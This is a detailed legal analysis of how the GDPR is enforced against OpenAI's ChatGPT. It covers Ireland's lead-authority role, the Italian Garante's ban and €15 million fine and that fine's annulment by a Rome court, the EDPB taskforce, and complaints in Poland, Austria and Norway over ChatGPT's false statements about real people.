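# OpenAI's Irish establishment and the data protection supervision of ChatGPT

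## How ChatGPT came under the Irish regulator

ChatGPT is a chatbot from OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's language models partly on text from the public internet, which contains a great deal of information about people, and users add more when they type something about themselves or others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers this information in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has had the main responsibility for enforcing the GDPR against OpenAI since 15 February 2024, because OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin, OpenAI Ireland Limited.

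The GDPR applies to almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person (personal data), including collecting, storing, using and sharing it. The legal term for this is "processing". Whoever processes personal data must have a legal ground for doing so, tell people about it and keep the data accurate. People can ask to see, correct or erase the data an organisation holds on them. These duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. The law covers a controller with no office in the EEA if it offers a service to people there.

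Each state enforces the rules through its own supervisory authority (Germany has several), which can investigate, order changes, prohibit processing and impose fines. The authorities also sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes opinions and guidelines and settles certain disputes among its members with binding decisions.

### The one-stop-shop

By default, under Article 55 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 55 GDPR Competence*, each data protection authority exercises its powers in its own state, so a service with users all over Europe could face parallel investigations of the same conduct. Under Article 56, companies with a base in the EEA avoid this through the "one-stop-shop", in which one "lead" authority takes charge and the others with a stake in the matter become "concerned" authorities.

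The arrangement covers only cross-border processing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor’s lead supervisory authority* (2023) describe two forms of it. A company may process data in the context of establishments in several states, or it may have a single establishment and process data in a way that substantially affects people in more than one state. An establishment can be small and take any legal form, such as a branch or a subsidiary, provided that it carries on a real activity through stable arrangements.

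The lead authority is that of the state where the controller has its "main establishment" or, if it has only one establishment in the EEA, its "single establishment". It investigates and deals with the company, but under Article 60 it must send a draft decision to the other concerned authorities, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them objects, the draft binds them all. If one does, the lead authority can revise the draft and circulate it again, with two weeks for objections, or keep its position and refer the dispute to the EDPB.

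Under Article 65, the EDPB has a month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and it can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still has no such majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then base its final decision on the EDPB's. So if the DPC proposed to clear OpenAI of a breach and the French authority objected with good reasons, the DPC could not simply override the objection and close the case. But the lead authority does control the start of the process, because the other authorities cannot object until it writes a draft decision.

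A concerned authority can also act itself in some circumstances. Article 56(2) lets it handle a complaint or infringement that relates only to an establishment in its own state or substantially affects people only there. It must first inform the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case. If the lead authority declines, the local one proceeds. Article 66 lets any concerned authority adopt provisional measures on its own territory, for at most three months, when people's rights need urgent protection. Neither route is well suited to an ordinary ChatGPT complaint, because OpenAI offers essentially the same service across the EEA, which makes it hard to show that a case is purely local, and emergency measures are only temporary.

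### From the launch to the switch

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EEA and therefore no lead authority. According to the EDPB's guidelines, such a company must deal with the authority of every state in which it is active, even if it appoints a local representative. In the spring of 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service, and authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own cases, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the authorities, but each kept its own powers. The Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, is now in the same position. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) counts a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel.

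OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The date comes from OpenAI's pleadings, as summarised by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later annulled an Italian fine against the company. For most of the following year, the subsidiary did not change who supervised ChatGPT. The US company still provided the service, and the national cases continued.

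The Dublin office followed in September 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Ireland's "talented workforce" and its support for innovation. But Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told Reuters that Dublin would not be the European headquarters. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* found the remark puzzling, since a headquarters there would have put the company under one privacy regulator instead of many, and Ireland's had a reputation for being friendly to large technology firms. The office was advertising nine jobs at the time, including a privacy programme manager, a privacy software engineer and an associate general counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

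Around the end of 2023, OpenAI emailed its users about new terms, which took effect on 15 February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, OpenAI Ireland became the company that provides ChatGPT to EEA residents, and the privacy policy identified the controllers responsible for their data. Mc Gowran (2024), in *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*, reported that the policy now listed the Irish company as controller for people in the EEA and Switzerland, while the San Francisco company remained the controller for British users.

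On the same day, according to OpenAI's pleadings in Rome, the DPC wrote to the company and formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as its establishment under the GDPR. The subsidiary had existed for almost eleven months by February 2024, when its role changed and the DPC accepted the change. Some later accounts, and one passage of the Rome judgment, wrongly date its founding to that month.

Other authorities soon acted on the recognition. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that the Dutch authority passed it a complaint on 2 April 2024. A Dutch resident had made the complaint in October 2023 about OpenAI's answer to a request for personal data. The Garante also accepted the DPC as lead authority, and announced in *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) that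 it had sent the DPC the part of its file on possible continuing infringements. It kept the rest and fined OpenAI. Whether it could do so depended on EDPB Opinion 8/2019, which deals with companies that acquire an establishment in the middle of a case.

### Is a subsidiary in Dublin enough?

The EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* dates from 13 February 2024, two days before the switch, and does not mention OpenAI. It responds to a question the French authority asked in October 2023 about whether a company's central administration in the EU automatically counts as its main establishment, or only if there is evidence that it takes the decisions about data.

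The EDPB said that an establishment in the EU qualifies as a company's main establishment only if there is evidence that it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If a company exercises both powers outside the EU, it has no main establishment for that processing and the one-stop-shop should not apply. Every national authority then remains free to act.

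The EDPB based part of its argument on the history of the law. The European Commission's original proposal would have allowed a company to have a main establishment even if it took no decisions about data in the EU, but the legislators removed that provision. The EDPB's other main argument was that a lead authority should be close to the people who can answer its questions and carry out any changes it orders, since an order to an office that cannot alter the processing would achieve little.

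This was stricter than the EDPB's guidelines of eleven months earlier, which conceded that the GDPR offers no solution for a company that takes all its decisions outside the EEA. The guidelines suggested that such a company designate an establishment with the authority to implement decisions and enough assets to bear liability. The opinion does not repeat that suggestion. Both documents put the burden of proof on the company and rule out "forum shopping", the choice of a regulator by mere declaration. A privacy policy can serve as evidence, but the authorities are supposed to check its claims.

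The November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024) names OpenAI Ireland as the controller "responsible for the processing" and the DPC as "our lead supervisory authority". But the policy opens in the name of OpenAI OpCo, the US company, and does not indicate where anyone decides what data to train on or how long to keep conversations. It does disclose that OpenAI processes Europeans' data on servers in the United States, though under the GDPR the location of equipment does not determine the main establishment. Under the EDPB's guidelines, that depends on where decisions get their final sign-off, where the responsible directors sit and where the power to carry decisions out lies. The public record does not establish any of these for OpenAI. The small number of vacancies in Dublin (nine in September 2023, and five a few months later by the count in Techzine's *OpenAI’s new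 Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns*) is at most weak evidence that the decisions are made elsewhere, since a handful of people could sign off on data processing.

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, took the sceptical side. When it complained about ChatGPT to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, it argued that the Dublin office was pro forma. It directed the complaint at OpenAI OpCo and asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. The reply of 23 May, as summarised in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, was that the authority would attempt a settlement and, failing that, send the complaint to Ireland, since OpenAI had its main establishment there. By January 2025 the file was with a complaint-handling unit of the DPC.

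The DPC's reasons do not appear to be public. In its record of the Dutch complaint, it says only that it "was deemed to be the competent authority" under Article 56(1), which covers both main and single establishments. OpenAI told the court in Rome that the Irish company was its establishment in the EU and pointed to the DPC's letter. The judge did not examine where OpenAI makes its decisions, and had little reason to, because the Garante also accepted the DPC as lead authority from 15 February 2024.

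She did, however, call OpenAI Ireland the "single establishment", whereas the Austrian authority had referred to a main establishment. The difference matters because the GDPR defines a main establishment only for controllers with establishments in more than one state. The EDPB expressly excluded single establishments from its opinion, but its guidelines treat a single establishment as the main one "by logic". On this reading, OpenAI needed only to have a genuine establishment in Dublin and no other in the EEA in February 2024, which is much easier than proving that its Dublin office made the decisions.

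The wording of the law and the EDPB's explicit reservation both favour OpenAI here, and the single-establishment reading is probably the best available explanation of what the DPC did. Still, the easier test is open to objection. The EDPB's point about an authority being close to the decision-makers applies as much to a company with one European office as to one with five, and it would be odd if a firm could lose its lead authority by expanding.

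This reading may also not last. OpenAI has since announced offices in Paris, Brussels and Munich, and their effect depends on who the controller actually is. If OpenAI Ireland decides how Europeans' data are used, the new offices change little, because the decisions and the power to implement them would still be in Dublin. If the controller is OpenAI OpCo, as noyb assumed in its complaint, the new offices could count as further establishments of the US company. Dublin would then no longer be the only establishment, and the stricter test of the 2024 opinion would apply. Under that test, OpenAI would have no main establishment in the EEA if the decisions were taken in San Francisco.

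Any concerned authority could raise the point and ask OpenAI for evidence of where the decisions are made. If the authorities then disagree about which of them is competent, the EDPB can settle the matter with a binding decision under Article 65. No authority appears to have taken the question that far.

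## The Italian ban, the fine and its annulment

Italy's case against OpenAI began with a software fault. OpenAI moved to Dublin during the case, which failed two years later because of that move.

### The breach and the ban

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The bug lasted nine hours and may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during that time, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the investigation.

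OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It reported the breach on 23 March, within the 72 hours the GDPR allows, but only to the Irish DPC. OpenAI, which was about to set up its Dublin subsidiary, later explained that it had assumed the DPC would inform the other authorities. The Garante learned of the breach from the press.

On 30 March, the Garante's president issued an emergency order (no. 112) that temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The grounds for the order went well beyond the bug. The Garante said that OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the many other people whose data it had collected, and had no apparent legal basis for training its models on that data. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

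The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, in order no. 114, on nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- let non-users object to the use of their data
- let users and non-users have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased
- show users the notice before they registered
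- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training, and choose either consent or "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the controller's purpose
- let users object too, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask all users in Italy for their age
- propose a stronger system of age verification by 31 May
- run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

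On 28 April, OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for processing personal data. It was still researching how to correct inaccurate data, and people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. The Cross-Border Data Forum nevertheless counts the ban as a practical success, because within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks. The early age checks relied on what users declared. OpenAI did not tell the Garante until September 2023 that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to estimate ages from selfies or check identity documents.

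OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over the information campaign. On 15 May, OpenAI reported that it had arranged a newspaper interview with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, bought space in two national dailies and put up a web page. It also proposed a joint educational video with the Garante. Three days later, the Garante objected that it had agreed to none of this. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television, but in June the Garante said the press and television plans fell below expectations and refused to lend its logo.

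The Garante then brought formal charges against OpenAI on 26 January 2024. The DPC became lead authority on 15 February, before OpenAI answered the charges in writing on 11 March and at a hearing on 11 April.

### The decision of November 2024

The Garante adopted order no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found five infringements and fined OpenAI €15 million.

| Finding | GDPR articles | When the Garante considered it complete | Fine |
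|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not report the breach to the Garante | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began processing | 5(2) and 6 | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, together with the next two |
| OpenAI did not properly inform users and non-users | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | 30 November 2022 | see above |
| OpenAI did not verify users' ages | 24 and 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | see above |
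| OpenAI did not carry out the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

Three of the findings date from the day of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI disputed that the GDPR applied to it then. It described the release as a research preview and argued that the law applied only once Europeans had discovered the product and begun to use it as a service. The Garante replied that the law's application depended on whether the company intended to offer a service. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and available online to people in the EU from the first day.

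The Garante faulted OpenAI for being unable to prove that it had chosen its legal basis in time. OpenAI had relied on legitimate interest, but the earliest document it could produce was a draft assessment of 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a language model on personal data, which matters far more to OpenAI and its competitors than the timing.

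On transparency, the Garante examined the privacy policy of 14 March 2023. The policy existed only in English, and the link to it appeared too late in the sign-up process for people to read it before entering their data. In the policy, OpenAI told users that it might use their data to "improve" its services, which the Garante considered too vague to cover training an AI model. The policy contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and articles it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have read them, especially if ChatGPT's popularity had been unexpected, as OpenAI also argued.

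OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. But its own terms required parental permission for users under 18, and it relied on its contract with users as the legal ground for providing the service. The Garante reasoned that without age checks, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with minors were valid. The Garante dropped a related charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because OpenAI did not rely on consent.

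Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in newspapers and on radio, television and the internet about ChatGPT and people's rights over their data. The Garante said this was its first use of a recent power to impose such campaigns. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

OpenAI considered the penalties disproportionate. At the hearing, it argued that the alleged infringements lasted only four months, that it had gained nothing from them and that its revenue was small. In its appeal, it called the fine unlawful and unfair in its amount, and the campaign disproportionate. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned whether the fine was proportionate when the Garante announced it.

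The fine was moderate relative to worldwide turnover, the measure the GDPR uses. It came to 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million, while the maximum of 4% would have been almost €38 million. The Garante's division of the fine is harder to defend. OpenAI was to pay almost 18 times as much for the inadequate information campaign as for the unreported breach. The Garante considered the campaign especially important because it was a condition for lifting the ban, and it treated the breach as minor because few people were affected and OpenAI had reacted quickly.

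### Finished and continuing infringements

When the Garante decided the case, the DPC had been lead authority for more than eight months. The Garante therefore divided the case by time. Because OpenAI had no lead authority until 15 February 2024, the Garante considered itself still competent for infringements that had ended by then. Only continuing infringements passed to the DPC.

The Garante therefore sent the DPC a sixth charge, that ChatGPT breached the accuracy principle by generating false information about people. OpenAI had described its accuracy measures as being in constant development, and the Garante concluded that the problem had not ended by February 2024. It also referred to the DPC the question of whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training, along with any other continuing infringements.

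The dates in the decision show how difficult this sorting can be. The Garante considered the transparency infringement complete on 30 November 2022, but its evidence was a privacy policy from March 2023. When it assessed the seriousness of the infringements, it described them as lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. Four months of inadequate information looks more like a continuing infringement that ended than a single act. On the Garante's theory this made no difference, since the infringement was over before OpenAI had its Irish establishment either way. But the difficulty of classifying it gave some support to OpenAI's complaint that the distinction left authorities too much discretion.

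### The judgment of the Rome court

OpenAI challenged order 755 in the Rome court. Filing the appeal automatically suspended the media campaign. On 21 March 2025, Judge Damiana Colla also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May.

The Tribunale di Roma lists ten grounds of appeal. The first was that the GDPR gave the DPC jurisdiction over the case. The second was that, even on the Garante's theory, the infringements were continuing and fell under the jurisdiction of the DPC in Dublin. The third disputed that the GDPR applied from the day of ChatGPT's release, and the next five each disputed one of the five findings. The last two concerned the fine and the media campaign.

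On 18 March 2026, the judge accepted the first ground and annulled the decision without considering the other nine. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had committed the alleged infringements or whether the fine was too high.

The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an EEA establishment. Both sides therefore argued from the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The French and Swedish authorities had asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed, and suggested several possible moments, from the receipt of a complaint to the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision. These are the passages that matter for OpenAI's case:

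- In paragraph 16, the EDPB said that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts.
- In paragraph 26, it required a company that moves its main establishment to prove that the move is effective. The establishment must be real and lasting, and the authorities should check this so that companies cannot change regulators artificially.
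- In paragraphs 30 to 32, it dealt with companies that create an establishment in the EEA while a case is pending. They benefit from the one-stop-shop, and "every pending proceeding" goes to the new lead authority. The first authority loses its role once the change is "effective and demonstrated".

OpenAI relied on paragraphs 30 to 32 of the EDPB's opinion. It argued that the Italian case was still pending in February 2024, since the Garante made its final decision only in November, and that the EDPB had made no exception for finished infringements. The Garante relied on paragraph 16, which it read as limiting the whole opinion to infringements still going on when the establishment appears. Both sides also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it, which OpenAI applied to the Garante's decision and the Garante applied to the infringement.

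The judge sided with OpenAI. She reasoned that the word "mainly" shows the EDPB did not mean to cover only continuing infringements. The EDPB was describing where the problem arises most often, because a long infringement is more likely to coincide with a change of establishment. The law in force had not changed between the infringements and the decision, but the facts had, and the EDPB had provided for such a change.

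She also had practical objections to the Garante's split. It is not always clear whether an infringement has ended, so the test would create the uncertainty that the EDPB wanted to avoid. A court would have to examine the substance of an infringement to decide whether the authority had been competent to examine it. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as had happened here. She added that other national authorities had sent their files on the same conduct to the DPC.

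The judge also found that none of the exceptions to the one-stop-shop applied. She cited two earlier rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, in which the Garante's power to impose penalties had depended on a company or stable organisation being present in Italy. OpenAI had neither. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, therefore places the judgment in a consistent line of case law. But the argument is too broad, because if the Garante needed an Italian establishment in every cross-border case, it could never have acted against a company with no office in Europe, and the judge herself accepted that it had opened this case lawfully in January 2024.

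### Problems with the reasoning

The judge acknowledged that the opinion is "soft law", an authoritative guide to interpretation but not a primary source of EU law. Her conclusion still depends heavily on it because the GDPR does not address changes in the middle of a case, and the opinion is less clear than she suggested. In the sentence containing the word "mainly", the EDPB also explained that infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time" for a change of establishment to take place in the meantime. The judge read this as a remark about probability, but the EDPB worded it as a requirement. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce seems to have understood the opinion much as the Garante did. In a footnote quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, the taskforce mentioned the transfer of pending cases in connection with continuing or continuous infringements.

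Still, OpenAI's reading of the text was stronger. The EDPB wrote "every pending proceeding" in the passage on exactly this situation, and one of its stated aims was to limit the risk of several authorities being competent at once. Under the Garante's split, OpenAI would have answered to the DPC for its current conduct and, for its conduct before 2024, to any national authority that still had an open case.

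A more serious gap concerns the condition that the change be effective and demonstrated. Without that condition, a company facing a fine could open an office in another country shortly before the decision and take the case away from the authority that had investigated it. The judge treated the DPC's letter of 15 February 2024 as sufficient, without examining where OpenAI makes decisions about data. In order 755, the Garante had cited the EDPB's warning that an establishment must be more than a bureaucratic step, but only to reject OpenAI's excuse for reporting the breach to Dublin in March 2023.

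The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the judgment in June 2026, shortly after the court's full reasoning became available, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Their article, *Establish, Then Escape*, accepts that the DPC is now the lead authority but doubts that it can penalise conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. They argue that the judge explained why the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case, but not how the DPC could have gained it. If they are right, no authority can now act on the launch of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek could also escape its pending European cases by opening an office in one EU country. They suggest that the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle the point.

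ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view, that the case merely passes to the DPC, which will presumably deal with the original allegations. The opinion offers some support for this. The EDPB wrote that a transferred proceeding continues under the new lead authority, which can use the evidence its predecessor collected. It is hard to see what would continue if the new authority had to disregard everything that happened before the transfer. But the EDPB did not specifically address infringements that had already ended, and OpenAI could raise the objection if the DPC tried to fine it for them.

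The judge cancelled OpenAI's guarantee and left each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new. She annulled order 755 as a whole, although OpenAI had asked her to annul only the fine and the media campaign. The Garante has since taken the decision off its website, "temporarily" according to the notice that replaced it. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to the Court of Cassation.

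## Complaints about false statements on real people

The Garante never decided whether ChatGPT breaches the accuracy principle by generating false information about people, and referred the question to the Irish data protection authority. Three people have filed separate complaints about the same problem in Poland, Austria and Norway.

The accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Individuals also have the right to obtain a copy of their data and learn where it came from (Article 15), to have errors corrected (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, to have data erased (Article 17). A company with an ordinary customer database can do all of this by finding the person's entry and changing or deleting it.

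OpenAI trains a language model by adjusting its numerical parameters until it is good at predicting which words follow others in a huge body of text. When a user asks about someone, the model uses those parameters to generate a likely answer, piece by piece. If the answer is false (a "hallucination"), the error may not come from any particular document, and OpenAI has no entry or line of text to correct.

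The training text is also hard to search. In the Dutch complaint recorded by the Data Protection Commission, OpenAI said that it did not index its training data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything the data contained about someone.

### The ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian ban. Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow Italy, and the Spanish authority announced a preliminary investigation the same day, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023). Because OpenAI had no lead authority, the national authorities could easily have reached different conclusions about the same service.

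In January 2024, the EDPB defined the taskforce's mandate more precisely, according to its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The authorities were to exchange information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinate their public statements and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach, but the taskforce could not decide cases.

The report, dated 23 May 2024, covers the investigations up to February 2024 and is not binding. The authorities described their conclusions as "preliminary views", and *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the law firm William Fry, notes that the report is not formal guidance.

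Much of the taskforce's report concerns web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground for scraping personal data. The taskforce did not decide whether this was valid, but said OpenAI would have to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data, and that its interest is balanced against the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour, such as excluding certain kinds of data or sources (public social media profiles, for example) and deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

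The taskforce accepted that OpenAI could not examine every item in such a large collection, but said the company had to prove its safeguards worked. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, with an exception for data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* notes that the taskforce did not consider public accessibility enough to meet this exception.

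On fairness, the taskforce said OpenAI could not pass its responsibilities to users, for example through terms that made them answerable for the personal data they typed in. On transparency, it accepted that OpenAI might not have to notify everyone whose data it had scraped, since the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But OpenAI had to tell users if it would train its models on their conversations.

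The taskforce's views on accuracy matter most for the complaints. It observed that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but that users are likely to take the answers as fact. OpenAI therefore had to warn them that the text might be "biased or made up". The taskforce considered such warnings helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024), and did not say what would be sufficient.

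The taskforce was similarly brief about individual rights. It said that people must be able to exercise them easily and that OpenAI must keep improving how it handles requests. It noted that OpenAI suggested erasure to people when technical limits prevented it from correcting an error, but did not decide whether erasure was an acceptable substitute.

About a year after the taskforce was set up, the national authorities voted 18 to 12 against extending its mandate to other generative AI tools, according to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*. They changed course after the Garante restricted DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), held on 11 February, record that the members extended the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement in general and agreed to coordinate their work on DeepSeek through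 it. They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent cases, without limiting any authority's power to act alone.

### A researcher's publications

The first of the three complainants was Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher. ChatGPT had written a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several articles he did not write. On 27 March 2023, he asked OpenAI to correct the reference and to tell him what data it held about him.

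OpenAI at first considered the request fulfilled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. In April, it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name. The correspondence continued until June, and some of OpenAI's answers contradicted each other. In one email, OpenAI seemed to say both that it made automated decisions with significant effects on people and that the rules on such decisions did not apply to it. It later corrected this.

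Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski (2023), filed *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* with the Polish authority, UODO, on 29 August. He relied on the rights of access and rectification, the duty to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and Article 25(1), which requires controllers to design their systems with data protection in mind. He did not invoke the accuracy principle itself. He asked UODO to order OpenAI to comply with Olejnik's requests and to submit its data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people that the GDPR requires for some kinds of processing.

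Three weeks later, UODO confirmed in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it was handling the complaint and would question OpenAI. UODO's deputy president said the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's whole approach to European data protection. Gawronski sent further legal arguments in November 2023. UODO does not appear to have published a decision since then.

### A wrong date of birth

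noyb filed the Austrian complaint on 29 April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed "public figure". Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of answering that it did not have the information.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI refused. It said it could block information in response to certain prompts, such as his name, but that this would filter out everything about him. He also asked for a copy of his data. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI did not disclose what data it processed, where the data came from or who had received it.

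noyb cited the accuracy principle and the rights of access and rectification. It asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensured the accuracy of personal data, to order it to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

In June, while the Austrian authority was trying to settle the case, OpenAI sent Schrems a new answer to his access request, which noyb still considered incomplete. On 22 July, the authority gave noyb two weeks to challenge a settlement. It also withheld an OpenAI letter as confidential, but accepted on 2 August that the letter was not. noyb filed its objections on 5 August. On 6 September, the authority concluded that Austria did not have sole jurisdiction over the case, and the file went to Dublin. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the complaint as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

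### A false murder conviction

The error in the Norwegian case was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder a third. According to the answer, the boys had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

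Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reported that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no real case behind the story. Holmen feared that people would believe it. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he said in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

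Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb called a template answer. noyb then filed a complaint with the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. The complaint relies only on the accuracy principle. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model (train it further) to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

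noyb again directed the complaint at the US company and argued that the Dublin office, for which it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support, had no real say over the model. This did not keep the case in Norway. Datatilsynet acknowledged the complaint the same day and sent updates in April and May. On 30 June 2025, noyb heard from the DPC, which had taken over as lead authority. The case was still pending in November 2026.

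### Whether ChatGPT's answers must be accurate

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The story about Holmen relates to him even though it is false, and the right to rectification would make little sense if false information did not count as personal data. The story also seems to count even though the model generated it instead of retrieving it from a file. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 addresses the separate question of whether a trained model itself contains personal data.

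When four Canadian privacy commissioners jointly investigated ChatGPT, OpenAI made another argument, that privacy law did not apply to answers users generated for personal or domestic purposes. The commissioners rejected this in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), because the exemptions for such purposes protect individuals in their private lives, not companies engaged in commerce. The decision has no force in Europe, but the GDPR's household exemption also covers only individuals, so the argument would probably fail there too.

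OpenAI has a better argument in the wording of the accuracy principle, because the GDPR requires inaccuracy to be judged "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT is meant to generate plausible text, and that it warns users not to rely on it. This would be a good answer if a user had asked for fiction, but Holmen asked a factual question about a real person, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public partly to answer such questions. The taskforce's observation that users are likely to believe the answers also counts against OpenAI.

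Even so, the principle requires reasonable steps, not perfection, and noyb sometimes demands more than that. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system should not generate data about individuals if it cannot produce accurate and transparent results. In the Norwegian complaint, noyb treated OpenAI's warning about possible errors as essentially an admission that its model cannot comply with the law. But a company can admit that its product makes mistakes and still have taken all reasonable steps to prevent them.

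OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT to decline questions about private individuals when it had no reliable information, or to say that it did not know a date of birth. Neither measure would have required OpenAI to keep a correctable record for each person. To decide what OpenAI could reasonably have done, the DPC would need technical evidence of how well such measures could have worked when ChatGPT gave these answers. It may expect more from OpenAI when the possible error is a false murder conviction than when it is a wrong date of birth.

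### Blocking, warnings and web search

OpenAI offered both Olejnik and Schrems a block instead of a correction. Treating a block as erasure is most defensible when the model invented the false statement, because there may be no stored sentence to delete and the block at least stops the statement from reaching anyone. The Garante accepted erasure as a fallback when it suspended its ban in April 2023, but it was not ruling on what the GDPR requires.

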